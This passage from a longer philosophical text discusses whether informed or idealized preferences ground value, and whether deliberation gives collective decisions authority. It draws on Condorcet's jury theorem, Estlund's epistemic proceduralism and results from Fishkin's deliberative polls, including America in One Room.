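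Sobel also rejects the claim that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Railton wanted to avoid a theory on which a person's good could be intolerably alien to her, but a good need not be alien just because she does not yet know she would like it. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to refuse their advice on the ground that the resulting desires would not be one's own. Letting every actual desire count would also give authority to desires a person rejects, such as a cigarette craving she wishes she did not have.

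A more modest theory might avoid idealizing altogether. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, counts only a person's actual intrinsic desires, the things she wants for their own sake. In an example from Williams, a man orders a gin and tonic and is given a glass containing petrol. On Hubin's theory he has no reason to drink it, because he wants gin. The ice-cream test also supplies information about means, because the taster already wanted a flavour she would enjoy. Sobel points out that Enoch cannot fall back on this approach, since Enoch asked Hubin to justify counting intrinsic desires and ignoring others. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but it does not rule out Hubin's theory. If Hubin's theory is right, people can use information to learn how to get what they already want for its own sake, but a change in their ends gains no authority from having followed a briefing.

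### From ice cream to prison sentences

Sobel says he needs the ice-cream test only to show that subjectivists have a reason of their own to idealize. He does not claim that it supports subjectivism in general, and he accepts that a subjectivist account becomes much more contentious outside matters of taste. Whether the test helps justify informed views about politics is a separate question.

The test already becomes harder to run within a single person's life. In earlier work, Sobel asked how anyone could get an accurate impression of all her possible first kisses. After one, she would no longer be a person who had never kissed anyone, so the others would not feel as they would have if they had come first. She could not clear the experience away before the next, as she could a taste. Someone choosing between life in a monastery and life with a large family has a similar problem, because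 living either life long enough to understand it would change how she experienced the other. Sobel acknowledges that an idealization loses its rationale to the extent that it cannot give an accurate impression of the options.

Public questions raise a further difficulty about what counts as part of an option. Suppose a resident is considering longer prison sentences for burglary. She can find out what they would cost, whether they would prevent burglaries, and a good deal about what it is like to be in a cell or to come home to a ransacked house. Suppose also that the longer sentences would be more than burglars deserve. If she needs to know this to understand the policy accurately, her information must include a moral fact, and the account again relies on an independent standard. Otherwise, she can understand the policy perfectly, in Sobel's sense, without having settled the question that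 matters most to her. A subjectivist will say that nothing is missing, because calling the sentences undeserved expresses one more response to them. The subjectivist may be right, but the ice-cream test doesn't help show it, since everyone already agrees that flavours have no comparable feature.

People also handle conflicts of taste and conflicts of moral view differently. If two friends want to eat at different restaurants, they can take turns, and it would be unreasonable for either to insist on always getting her way. But if one thinks a punishment is cruel and the other does not, the first need not agree to inflict it half the time. Enoch has argued elsewhere that this difference counts against treating moral disputes as clashes of preference. A response-dependence theorist can reply that moral attitudes are a special kind of response, on which people may stand firm. She then has to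 explain what makes them special, and she cannot draw that explanation from an account of taste.

### Enoch's rejoinder and Dorsey's distinction

Enoch was not satisfied with Sobel's reply, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he returns to the complaint that philosophers who think our responses constitute value usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. Sobel has identified a real difference between informed and uninformed desires, but a critic can still ask why that difference should bear on value. Desires that people have held since childhood also differ from their other desires, and nobody thinks that this alone makes their objects better.

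Sobel has the stronger argument about a person's own good. If a woman's attitude to a marriage determines whether it is good for her, it would be strange to consult her attitude to a different marriage that exists only in her imagination. Holding a desire for a long time does not connect it to its object in the way that information does. But this defence assumes, as subjectivists do, that her attitude determines what is good for her. It shows that subjectivists have reason to care about information, but it gives realists no new reason to become subjectivists.

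Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks that critics and defenders both overlook the very different roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory. He argues that subjectivism, at its heart, requires us to idealize people's favourable attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

Everyday examples show why the roles need separating. Cleaning a taster's palate lets her find out what a flavour is like. Letting an exhausted man decide in the morning makes his answer more likely to express what he favours, though he learns nothing new about his options. Taking a woman to the opera every week for a year may give her a new taste for it. Sobel's rationale covers the taster, but it does not explain why the tired man should wait, since he may already understand his options fully. It covers the woman at the opera if the year showed her what opera is like, but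 not if it changed her tastes. A weekend of briefings and discussion may do all three things to the same participant, and a defence of one does not automatically extend to the others.

### Colour, jokes and a town clock

Jurjako thinks subjectivists can still give the natural answer, and he uses colour to show how. Research on vision casts doubt on whether colour belongs to the surfaces of things, as it seems to. Light of different wavelengths can produce the same colour experience in a normal observer, and hues form a circle, whereas wavelengths lie along a line. Some philosophers still defend colours as objective properties, but Jurjako needs only the respectable alternative that a thing is red because it tends to look red to people with normal vision in normal conditions.

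A red car may not look red at night under sodium lamps. A buyer who knows this has good reason to wait for daylight before judging its colour, even if colour depends on human vision. Her reason depends on the difference between how the car looks now and how it would look in daylight. Jurjako also imagines someone who has always checked colours in good light, then reads the science and comes to believe that colour depends on our responses. She has no reason to trust daylight any less than before, so her method never required colours to be independent of human responses, even if she once thought they were. In Jurjako's view, Enoch drew a conclusion about what value is from a premise about how people find things out.

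Humour damages Enoch's argument more than colour does, because we can accept the example without revising any of our views. Most people already think that jokes are funny because they amuse us. They also correct their sense of what is funny when they get better information, without supposing that jokes would be funny in a world where nobody laughed. Jurjako quotes the philosopher Crispin Wright on a politician's reply to a heckler that depends on an ambiguity in the heckler's question. If the listener misheard the question and it was not ambiguous, the reply was not funny, even if she laughed.

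The watch example can be varied so that the truth depends on the instrument. Suppose a by-law says that pubs must close when the town-hall clock, if in working order, strikes eleven. Closing time depends on the clock, but the council still has a reason to repair it if it runs slow, because it may not strike eleven tonight when a working clock would. So improving an instrument can make sense even when the truth depends on it. Enoch can reply that this explains why the council should repair the clock, but not why the by-law mentions working order. The council would presumably answer that customers and publicans need a predictable closing time, which is a good answer but appeals to a value that the clock did not create.

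Jurjako suggests that daylight counts as normal for seeing colour because colour vision helped our ancestors recognize food and mates, and worked best for this in daylight. He acknowledges that people's preferences and ways of reasoning vary far more than their colour vision, but sets this aside because his argument needs only a structural similarity between the two accounts. That is enough for a reply to Enoch, but the variation matters a great deal in a public discussion. Well-informed residents may remain divided about the tram, even though almost everyone with normal sight will call the car red in daylight. A response-dependence theory would then need an account of whose responses count.

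### What follows for a view formed by deliberation

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who agreed with Enoch's criticism, raised a related objection about why people should deliberate at all. In a passage that Jurjako quotes, Parfit starts from the claim that people ought to learn more about the possible outcomes before making important decisions, to form better-informed aims. He thought this could be true only if outcomes have features that by themselves give people reasons to want or avoid them. Subjectivists deny that outcomes have such features, so Parfit concluded that they cannot explain why they recommend learning more. Jurjako answers that the features of an outcome can give a person reasons because of how she would respond to them. On that view, Nora, who is thinking of taking a job abroad, should find out what the work and the city are like because they may or may not suit her.

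Suppose Nora visits the city, talks to people who have moved there and comes home wanting to move. A realist can treat her new preference as evidence that moving would be better for her. If the realist started at even odds and Nora's change of mind doubles them, the realist should now put the chance at two in three. The realist can also believe that Nora would be wrong to move however much Nora knew, for example because the job consists of deceiving pensioners and a life spent doing that is bad even for someone who enjoys it.

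A subjectivist gives constitutive weight to what Nora would want if she accurately understood both lives, and one visit gives her far less understanding than that. So the subjectivist, too, treats Nora's actual preference as evidence, though of a different fact: what Nora would want if she fully understood both lives. The subjectivist may think it very good evidence, since a visit is a sensible way to find out whether one likes a place, but cannot treat the preference Nora has on coming home as settling the matter.

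Someone undecided between realism and subjectivism can combine the estimates that follow from each. Suppose she gives each theory an even chance, and thinks that if subjectivism is true, there is a 90 per cent chance that Nora would still want to go if Nora fully understood what going involved. If Nora's change of mind does not itself favour either theory, the chance that going is better for Nora is half of two in three plus half of 90 per cent, or about 78 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that a person can rely on Nora's informed preference without first settling what makes things good, though she should be less confident than a convinced subjectivist would be.

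These estimates do not automatically apply to a public question. Suppose Nora's town holds a weekend discussion about burglary, and most participants come to favour shorter sentences. A realist will ask whether the participants would be more likely to reach this view if shorter sentences were just. If a second group, equally well briefed, comes to favour longer ones, the realist will conclude that at least one group is wrong and trust both less.

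Subjectivism about a person's own good does not determine which criminal sentences are just, because sentences also affect other people's good. A subjectivist who extends her theory to morality, and ties what is right to each group's own responses, can say that both groups are right by their own standards. But the court still has to choose one sentence, so it cannot act on both groups' answers.

Someone undecided between the theories therefore has less to go on here than she had with Nora's job. She has no constitutive guarantee, and she can treat the discussion as evidence only as far as she has reason to think it improved the participants' judgment about justice. If the town then voted fairly, the result would also have procedural weight, whichever theory is true.

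## What discussion with others adds to information

Nora's town could have supplied the same facts much more cheaply by mailing its burglary briefing to every participant and asking for their views a week later. Deliberative democrats, who hold that citizens should settle public questions by reasoning together, also want people to meet and argue. They think that people who have to answer one another form better views than people who read alone, or that everyone affected has more reason to accept their decisions.

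Someone reading alone can favour longer sentences simply because she wants burglars off her street, but discussion requires her to persuade other people. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen argues in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) that a person's preference may be reason enough for her to propose something, but people who do not share it cannot be expected to accept the proposal for that reason. A shopkeeper who wants longer sentences because burglars have twice broken his window must find a reason that the mother of a boy on probation could also accept, such as evidence that longer sentences prevent break-ins. If he looks for one and fails, he has learned something about his proposal that was not in the briefing.

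People can also give reasons insincerely. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* describes the American debate before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, in which defenders and critics of the war suspected each other of presenting partisan politics as argument. Even so, the government kept trying to justify its decision, and its opponents kept answering with reasoned criticism. Opponents can at least test a rationalization that is made public, though the speaker may not change his mind if it fails.

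Discussion also brings out interests that the writers of a briefing overlooked. A prisoner's partner might mention that the nearest prison is three hours away by bus and that their children have stopped visiting. Participants can also challenge weak arguments. If someone claims that longer sentences will deter burglars, a retired probation officer can ask whether burglars know what the sentences are. A careful reader could think of that objection on her own, but a neighbour who disagrees with her has more reason to look for it.

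The organizers could add the bus journey and the officer's question to the next edition of the briefing. If discussion only supplied details like these, it would just be a way to write better briefings. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher and social theorist, gave agreement itself a larger role.

### Habermas's discourse principle

Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, states the discourse principle, which he labels (D), as a condition on norms, meaning general rules about how to act:

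(D) A norm can claim to be valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it as a participant in a practical discourse.

A practical discourse is an argument about what to do, in which people try to convince one another with reasons. Accepting a proposal here means being convinced by it, so agreeing to a bargain does not count. If one villager owns the only well and the others agree to his price because they are thirsty, he has not convinced them that the price is right.

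A second principle, (U), for universalization, tells the participants what to consider. A norm is valid when all concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable effects, on each person's interests and values, of everyone's following it. Habermas lists four conditions as the most important features of the argument itself:

1. Nobody may exclude a person who could make a relevant contribution.
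2. Everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute.
3. Participants mean what they say.
4. No external or internal coercion affects the participants, so that only the better reasons lead them to say yes or no.

Habermas thinks agreement under these conditions helps to make a norm valid, whereas agreement about a fact, such as geologists' agreement that a slope is unstable, is only evidence for it. Agreement only partly constitutes a norm's validity, because he also thinks that people discover something when they find a norm convincing, and that they can get it wrong.

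Enoch's question about idealizing applies here too. If agreement helps to make norms valid, why must it be reached under these conditions? Habermas answers that anyone who seriously argues already presupposes these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that he identifies such presuppositions by looking for self-undermining statements, like "It is raining but I don't believe it". A chairman would similarly undermine his own claim if he announced that his arguments had convinced the whole town but that he had locked the dissenters out.

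That is a good reason for the chairman to unlock the door, but Habermas also wanted to derive (U) from the rules of argument and a weak idea of what it is to justify a norm. According to the encyclopedia, neither his critics nor his followers think the derivation works, with one possible exception, and he gradually added stronger premises. Seyla Benhabib, an early critic, proposed relying on (D) alone and supporting it with openly moral premises about respect and reciprocity. Habermas himself says that the duties people have in an argument are not moral duties that apply outside it, so a landowner could listen fairly to his tenants and still ask why their interests should limit what he does afterward. To answer him, a defender of (U) needs a bridge premise with some moral content.

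### Cohen's ideal procedure

Cohen described an ideal procedure for making collective decisions, which has four features:

1. Deliberation is free. Participants regard only its results, and the preconditions for holding it, as binding on them, and they treat the fact that they reached a decision this way as sufficient reason to comply.
2. It is reasoned. Participants give reasons for proposing, supporting or criticizing a measure, and expect those reasons, and not anyone's power, to decide its fate.
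3. The parties are equal, both formally and substantively. Formally, each can put issues on the agenda, propose solutions, offer reasons and have an equal voice in the decision. Substantively, the existing distribution of power and resources does not affect their chances to contribute.
4. The parties aim at a consensus that rests on reasons persuasive to all of them. If they cannot reach one, they vote under some form of majority rule.

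For Cohen, an outcome is legitimate if and only if equals could agree to it freely after reasoning together.

Fabienne Peter, a political philosopher, argues that equality presents deliberative democrats with a dilemma. If they require only equal formal rights, a resident who works nights or fears her landlord will have less chance than others to influence the outcome. If they also require whatever would make those chances equal, they have to settle in advance some of the questions they wanted citizens to discuss about who should have what.

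Another problem with a vote is that, unlike a consensus, it leaves some people believing the decision is wrong. The forty who lose a vote of 60 to 40 might defer to the majority because so many people are unlikely to be mistaken, or comply because the process was fair.

### Whether a group is likely to be right

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave the first of these reasons a mathematical form in 1785. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, concerns a choice between two options by majority vote, and it assumes that the voters are competent and independent. In the simplest version, each voter has the same probability p, greater than one half, of choosing the right option, and one voter's being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. For n voters, with n odd:

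probability that the majority is right = sum, over every k greater than n/2, of (number of ways to choose k voters from n) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Suppose three voters are each right with probability 0.55. All three are right with probability 0.55³, or 0.166, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 0.408. The majority is therefore right about 57 per cent of the time.

If 101 people vote independently and each is right with probability 0.55, the majority is right when at least 51 votes are correct. The number of correct votes averages 55.55, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. A larger group would be right more often. If each voter were right with probability 0.45, however, the majority of the 101 would be right only about 16 per cent of the time.

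If all 101 voters copy one newspaper that is right with probability 0.55, the majority is right only 55 per cent of the time. A sceptic who had given the winning option a 10 per cent chance of being right should raise that to more than 33 per cent if the voters judged independently, but only to about 12 per cent if they all copied the newspaper.

Discussion can make voters more accurate but less independent. Suppose the majority of a group of 99 people would be right about 84 per cent of the time if they voted separately. Before voting, they sit at eleven tables of nine and talk until everyone at each table agrees. If the tables are independent of one another and discussion makes each table right with probability 0.65, the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time, so the gain in accuracy slightly outweighs the loss of independence. If they instead sit in one hall and all follow a single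 confident speaker, who is also right with probability 0.65, the majority is right only 65 per cent of the time. Like-minded people can also push one another further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization.

Even people who never meet read the same news and rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) note that real voters notoriously violate the independence assumption, and they prove a different theorem, in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. For a simplified example, suppose that the available evidence supports the right answer on four questions in five, and that each voter is right on those with probability 0.6. On the fifth question the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.35. Each voter's average accuracy is still 0.55, but a majority of 101 voters is right only about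 78 per cent of the time. No crowd, however large, can be right more than 80 per cent of the time, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

In this example, the votes are independent on any one question, but the voters are not competent on the misleading questions. Averaged over all the questions, the voters are competent, but their votes are not independent because they tend to go wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two assumptions of Condorcet's theorem, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. Their revised theorem makes deliberation and education important again, whereas under Condorcet's a large enough crowd hardly needs them. If discussion exposed the misleading evidence on half the misleading questions, the ceiling in the example would rise from 80 to 90 per cent.

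In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) doubts that Condorcet's theorem can support democratic decisions, because political choices often have more than two options and because voters have to be clearly better than a coin flip. He understates the second problem when he describes the majority of 1,000 people who are each right 51 per cent of the time as almost certain to be right. The probability is about 73 per cent. His third doubt is the most serious. Where racism or sexism is systematic, people could easily do worse than a coin flip on questions of race or sex, and the theorem implies that a larger electorate would then be more likely to be wrong.

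The theorem also assumes that one option is right, which may not be true of a choice between ice-cream flavours. A realist about justice thinks it is true of prison sentences. The theorem shows her how much depends on whether the people in the hall are right 55 or 45 per cent of the time, but without a list of right answers she cannot measure their accuracy.

### Why the losing side should comply

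Suppose the town votes 60 to 40 for the tram after a full discussion, and Omar, who voted against it, still thinks it is a mistake. He doubts that his neighbours are good judges of transport. Why should he pay the tram tax?

One answer is that everyone had an equal say, and Omar would be claiming a greater say than others if he complied only when he won. Another appeals to self-rule. Lafont describes an ideal in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?* on which a law's validity depends partly on whether it is just or good, and partly on whether the people who must live under it made it.

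Estlund objects that if fairness were enough, the town could flip a coin, which treats everyone equally because nobody can influence the outcome. Hardly anyone would accept laws made this way, and Estlund thinks the natural explanation is that people expect citizens' views to be at least somewhat intelligent. A defender of fairness can answer that giving everyone an equal say is different from giving nobody a say. The neighbours choosing between vegetables and a lawn may each want a vote without supposing that any of them knows better. That answer works well for the garden but is much weaker for a criminal trial, since nobody should go to prison because of a procedure that was fair to everyone but ignored the evidence.

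Estlund's own view, epistemic proceduralism, combines fairness with accuracy. It holds that a democratic decision binds people because of the procedure that produced it, and that the procedure can bind them partly because it tends to produce correct decisions. A particular decision can therefore be wrong and still be binding. Estlund compares this to a jury trial. When a properly conducted trial reaches the wrong verdict, the jailer may not decide for himself to release an innocent man who was convicted, and neighbours may not themselves punish a guilty man who was acquitted. But they would have little reason to respect the verdict if the court had chosen it at random.

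Estlund applies the same structure to a tax law that charges him more than is just. The legislature passed it after ample debate, in which others answered his objections, though badly. He thinks he has to pay as long as he can still live a decent life.

Democracy has to be more accurate than chance for this, and the most accurate of the procedures that people could generally accept. It does not have to be highly accurate, or more accurate than every alternative. Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but he thinks citizens can reasonably refuse to recognize any particular group as the experts. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. He gives no weight to some objections, such as those of a person who believes his own race has a right to rule others.

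Omar therefore has a reason to pay for the tram but, on Estlund's view, little reason to change his mind about it. If prejudice makes voters less likely than a coin flip to get a question right, Estlund's view gives no reason to obey the majority's decision on it, even if everyone had an equal vote.

A trial's authority also depends on its place in a public system of justice. Twelve people who discussed the evidence just as carefully in a café could not send anyone to prison. Similarly, a weekend discussion among 200 residents does not bind Omar unless the town has given the group the power to decide.

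### Whether hypothetical agreement is enough

Habermas and Cohen both refer to what people could agree to, and most people affected by a decision never discuss it. A defender of the tram might therefore tell Omar that he would have agreed to it if he had taken part in a good discussion.

An actual agreement can bind Omar simply because he made it. If he promised to contribute to the tram, he owes the money even if he promised for poor reasons. His neighbour has to ask before taking his car, even if she knows he would lend it to her, because a hypothetical agreement cannot bind him the way an actual one can.

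What people would agree to can still be a sign of good reasons. If well-informed residents with very different interests would all accept the tram, something about it would presumably have convinced them, and Omar can examine what that is. But someone first has to show that they would accept it. Estlund (2006), in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, attributes to Habermas the view that without an actual discussion, a philosopher cannot credibly claim to know what people would conclude in an ideal one. An actual agreement is then evidence about an ideal one, though it is weaker evidence the further the discussion falls short of the ideal.

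Even in an actual discussion, participants have to imagine much of what others would say, because many norms affect people who cannot attend, including people not yet born. In the extreme case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, two people speak on behalf of everyone else. It is then hard to see why their conversation should carry much more authority than the thoughts of one conscientious person who imagines the same points of view.

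Estlund bases authority on a different hypothetical, which he calls normative consent. Suppose a friend has often helped Omar and now needs his help cleaning a garage, with the friend directing the work. Omar would be wrong to refuse. Estlund holds that a wrongful refusal doesn't release Omar, so he has to follow his friend's directions as though he had agreed. The argument doesn't give the friend a right to force Omar to help. It also doesn't apply to property, so if Omar wrongly refused to lend his car, his friend would still have no right to take it. Estlund thinks the state has authority for a similar reason, because everyone would be wrong to refuse to commit to a decent system of public justice when going without one would be a humanitarian disaster. He extends the argument to democratic lawmaking.

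A critic can reply that the hypothetical consent is unnecessary, since Omar should help because he owes his friend a favour. Estlund can point out that owing help is different from having to take instructions. If his friend has authority over him, Omar should stack the boxes on the left because his friend told him to. But this authority still depends on the claim that Omar would be wrong to refuse it. Someone who denies that claim has no reason to accept the hypothetical consent either, so the consent is not an independent source of authority.

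### Whether closer to the ideal is better

No actual discussion meets all of these conditions. Cohen wrote that institutions should mirror the ideal procedure as far as possible, which may suggest that a discussion that meets most of the conditions has most of the authority. Estlund argues that this does not follow, because when one of several desirable conditions fails, meeting more of the others can make matters worse. Economists call this the problem of the second best.

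In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) discusses two surgeons, Slice and Patch, who could save a dying patient if Slice made the incision and Patch closed it. If Patch is not going to stitch the incision, Slice should not cut. Making the incision properly and leaving it open is closer to a complete operation than not operating at all, but it is worse for the patient.

Correcting only some of the information can do harm in the same way. Suppose the tram would cost 100 million and carry 10,000 passengers a day, which is a cost of 10,000 per daily passenger. The briefing overstates both figures by a fifth, at 120 million and 12,000 passengers, so the cost per passenger is still correct. If an editor then corrects only the number of passengers, the cost per passenger rises to 12,000. The briefing now contains fewer errors but gives readers a less accurate view of whether the tram is good value.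 Adding discussion can also do harm if participants are not equal, for instance if people who would have voted independently all defer to a local dignitary who is no more accurate than they are.

Estlund's main concern is power. Suppose a developer who would profit from the tram buys every advertisement in the local paper. If his opponents only argue politely, most residents will hear only his side. Estlund thinks the opponents may picket or heckle. This takes the debate even further from the ideal, but it may bring the result closer to what an ideal discussion would have produced. Estlund allows such tactics only to people whose views power has kept from a proper hearing, and they may not silence the other side completely. But both sides may sincerely think they have been denied a proper hearing. Estlund accepts that disruption can escalate and that using it takes judgment, but the people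 making that judgment will often be the ones who want to disrupt.

He recommends stricter rules for legislatures, courts and town meetings, which can come closer to the ideal, while leaving people free to speak more roughly elsewhere. A moderated weekend discussion is more like a town meeting than a street protest, so strict rules are probably right for it too. But good rules may not be enough if the parties have very unequal power outside the room. In a passage quoted in *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen says that firms that can move their investment elsewhere at little cost are unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoned deliberation with their workers about labour standards. Even if a moderator gave both sides equal time, the workers would know that the firm could leave if it lost the argument.

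## What deliberative polls find

Deliberative polls follow strict rules of the kind Estlund recommends for town meetings. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first such poll in Britain in 1994. By June 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025), which he founded, counted 160 earlier projects in the same format. These polls measure what people judge under something like conditions C, so they provide evidence for line 1 of the argument from preference to value.

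### The procedure

Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, describe a procedure that most of the polls follow:

1. The organizers draw a random sample of the population and survey it before anyone has seen any material.
2. They invite the people in the sample to an event that usually lasts a weekend, and normally pay them to come.
3. They send those who accept a briefing that sets out the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with different views checks it for balance and accuracy.
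4. They divide the participants at random into small groups. In each group, a trained moderator keeps the discussion civil, encourages quiet people to speak and makes sure that the main arguments on every side come up.
5. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts or policymakers who disagree with one another.
6. The participants fill in the first questionnaire again, confidentially.
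7. In many of the polls, a control group answers the questionnaire without having had the briefing or the discussion.

The control group shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. If support for a tram rises from 50 to 65 per cent among participants and from 50 to 53 per cent among controls, the event accounts for 12 of the 15 points.

Nobody asks the groups to reach agreement or vote by a show of hands. Cohen's ideal parties aim at consensus, whereas Fishkin wants each person's own judgment, and a confidential questionnaire gives participants less reason to go along with their table. Fishkin and Luskin also set a looser standard than Cohen does for the reasons people give, so a participant may argue from a religious premise that half the room rejects. They count a discussion as deliberative to the extent that participants get their facts right, answer one another's arguments, listen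 civilly, judge arguments on their merits and hear every view that a significant part of the population holds.

A Danish poll before the country's 2000 referendum on the euro suggests that the balance makes a difference. The organizers also surveyed participants when they arrived. In the weeks before the event, supporters and opponents of the euro had mostly learned facts that favoured their own side. Over the weekend, each side learned more of the facts it had been avoiding.

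### What the public would think and whether it would be right

Fishkin claims that the second survey shows what the whole public would think if everybody could consider the issue under good conditions. Nobody can check this directly, because the whole public never does so. The claim rests on the control group, which shows whether the event changed the participants' views, and on random sampling, which makes it likely that other people would have changed in a similar way. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error on a percentage is

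margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of the sample that favours a proposal and n is the number of people in it. With 523 people divided evenly, the margin is about 4 percentage points either way.

Fishkin and Luskin do not make the further claim that the public would then be right. They say the result has "some recommending force" for policymakers and, with qualifications, for the public, because it is a better-informed cue than an ordinary poll. But even a recommendation needs the bridge premise (line 2).

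Deliberative polls are useful to someone who already gives less weight to uninformed views. In a 1999 Australian poll on whether the country should become a republic, participants learned how the proposed constitution would work. The share who knew that the prime minister could remove the president at any time, subject to later approval by the House of Representatives, rose from 16 to 73 per cent. Support for the republic rose by 16 points. Across the polls that Fishkin and Luskin review, the participants who knew most at the end accounted for a disproportionate part of the change in opinion. This suggests that the later views were better informed, though it doesn't show that Australia would have been better off as a republic.

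### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll, America in One Room, brought 526 registered American voters to a hotel in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019, and 523 of them completed it. Helena, an organization that sponsors projects on social problems, convened it with Fishkin's team. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants and 844 controls from a standing panel that represents the national population. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event.

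The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15 per cent of Democrats and at least 15 per cent of Republicans began at opposite ends of the scale, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme. Opinions on several of the 26 changed a great deal:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
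|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 58% → 75% against | 65% → 34% for |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | 63% → 78% against | 79% → 40% for |
| Continue DACA, which protects some immigrants who arrived as children | 89% → 95% for | 36% → 61% for |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 76% → 80% against | 69% → 48% for |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 66% → 88% for | 23% → 62% for |
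| Raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour | 82% → 59% for | 63% → 71% against |
| Enrol everyone in a more generous Medicare | 70% → 56% for | 63% → 66% against |
| Give every newborn a government bond that matures at 18 ("baby bonds") | 62% → 21% for | 15% → 5% for |

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that, after deliberating, Republicans became much less keen on restricting immigration and Democrats much less keen on expensive social programmes. The control group hardly changed. The two parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the narrowing was statistically significant on 20 of them after comparison with the controls.

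Democrats and Republicans sometimes moved closer together by shifting in the same direction. Average support for the minimum wage proposal fell from 8.31 to 6.34 among Democrats and from 3.26 to 2.57 among Republicans. The gap between them shrank from 5.05 points to 3.77 because Democrats moved further.

On all 26 proposals, participants who began at 0 or 10 also moved closer to those at the opposite extreme, and they moved significantly further than the controls did. The comparison matters because someone at 0 or 10 can only stay there or move inwards. If people's answers vary at all from one survey to the next, those at the extremes will seem to moderate even if nothing has persuaded them, but the controls had the same chance to drift inwards.

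Democrats and Republicans also came to like each other more. On a "feeling thermometer" that runs from cold to warm, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats by 14.

Bzdek's *Can deliberation save democracy?* summarizes Fishkin's explanation of the largest changes in policy views. In his account, many Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes, then learned that they do pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates. Democrats learned what baby bonds would cost and decided that the country could not afford them. If this is what happened, many participants changed their views because they corrected a belief about means, and a sceptic has most reason to respect changes of that kind. But surveys taken before and after deliberation cannot establish that explanation. Participants also talked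 about undocumented relatives and acquaintances, which may have made one side of the question vivid, as the relief camp did for Dev.

### What remained after ten months

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the participants and the controls again in July 2020. They averaged each person's ratings of the 26 polarized proposals on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend in Dallas, the participants had moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four topics. Ten months later, they had moved much of the way back toward their original views, and the remaining changes seemed to disappear in comparison with the control group.

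Fishkin and colleagues reply that this does not matter for a public consultation. They want to know what participants think when the issues are fresh and the participants have just engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade and participants return to their usual friends and news sources, so the organizers should expect participants' views to drift back.

The reply works if people went back to their old views because they forgot what they had learned, since they were still better informed that Sunday in Dallas. It works less well if they remembered the arguments but, after thinking about them at home, found them weaker than they had seemed in Dallas, because the later view would then be the more considered one. Either way, line 1 remains true of what people judged that Sunday. But a legislator who acts on the result cannot assume that even the participants will still agree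 with her a year later.

The difference between the participants' votes and the controls' lasted longer. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 points in the control group and by 28.2 points among the participants. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". The participants followed the campaign more closely than the controls, were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and learned more about politics in the following months.

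The size of the difference is hard to explain in this way. A gap of 24.4 points in Biden's lead corresponds to about 12 points in his share of the vote, if the same share of each group backed one of the two candidates. Fishkin and colleagues estimate that the weekend's effect on policy views raised the probability of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall, and by about 6 among people who started in the middle of the scale or slightly to the left of it. Paying more attention to the campaign, feeling more confident and knowing more made people more likely to intend to vote, but had no significant effect on whether they intended to vote for Biden.

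The researchers tested whether the weekend had simply attracted people who were going to vote for Biden anyway. They used the control group to estimate how people's characteristics and opinions in 2019 predicted their voting intentions in 2020, then applied those estimates to the participants. The predictions were close for most participants, but understated support for Biden among those who had started near the middle. This makes it less likely that the two groups differed from the beginning, though they may have differed in ways the survey did not measure.

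### Later rounds

In 2021 the organizers held a second round online, on climate and energy, with 962 participants and 661 controls. Software managed the queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds and prompted people who had said nothing. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear power plants, while most Republicans remained wary of a fixed date for giving up oil and gas.

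A third round, on elections and voting, took place in June 2023, according to NORC's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* (2023). The organizers surveyed its more than 500 participants again about three months later, and a follow-up summary, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, gives these results for all participants together:

| View | Before | After | Three months later | Share of the change that remained |
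|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore felons' voting rights on release from prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at the polls and during the count | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75% | 92% | 85% | 59% |
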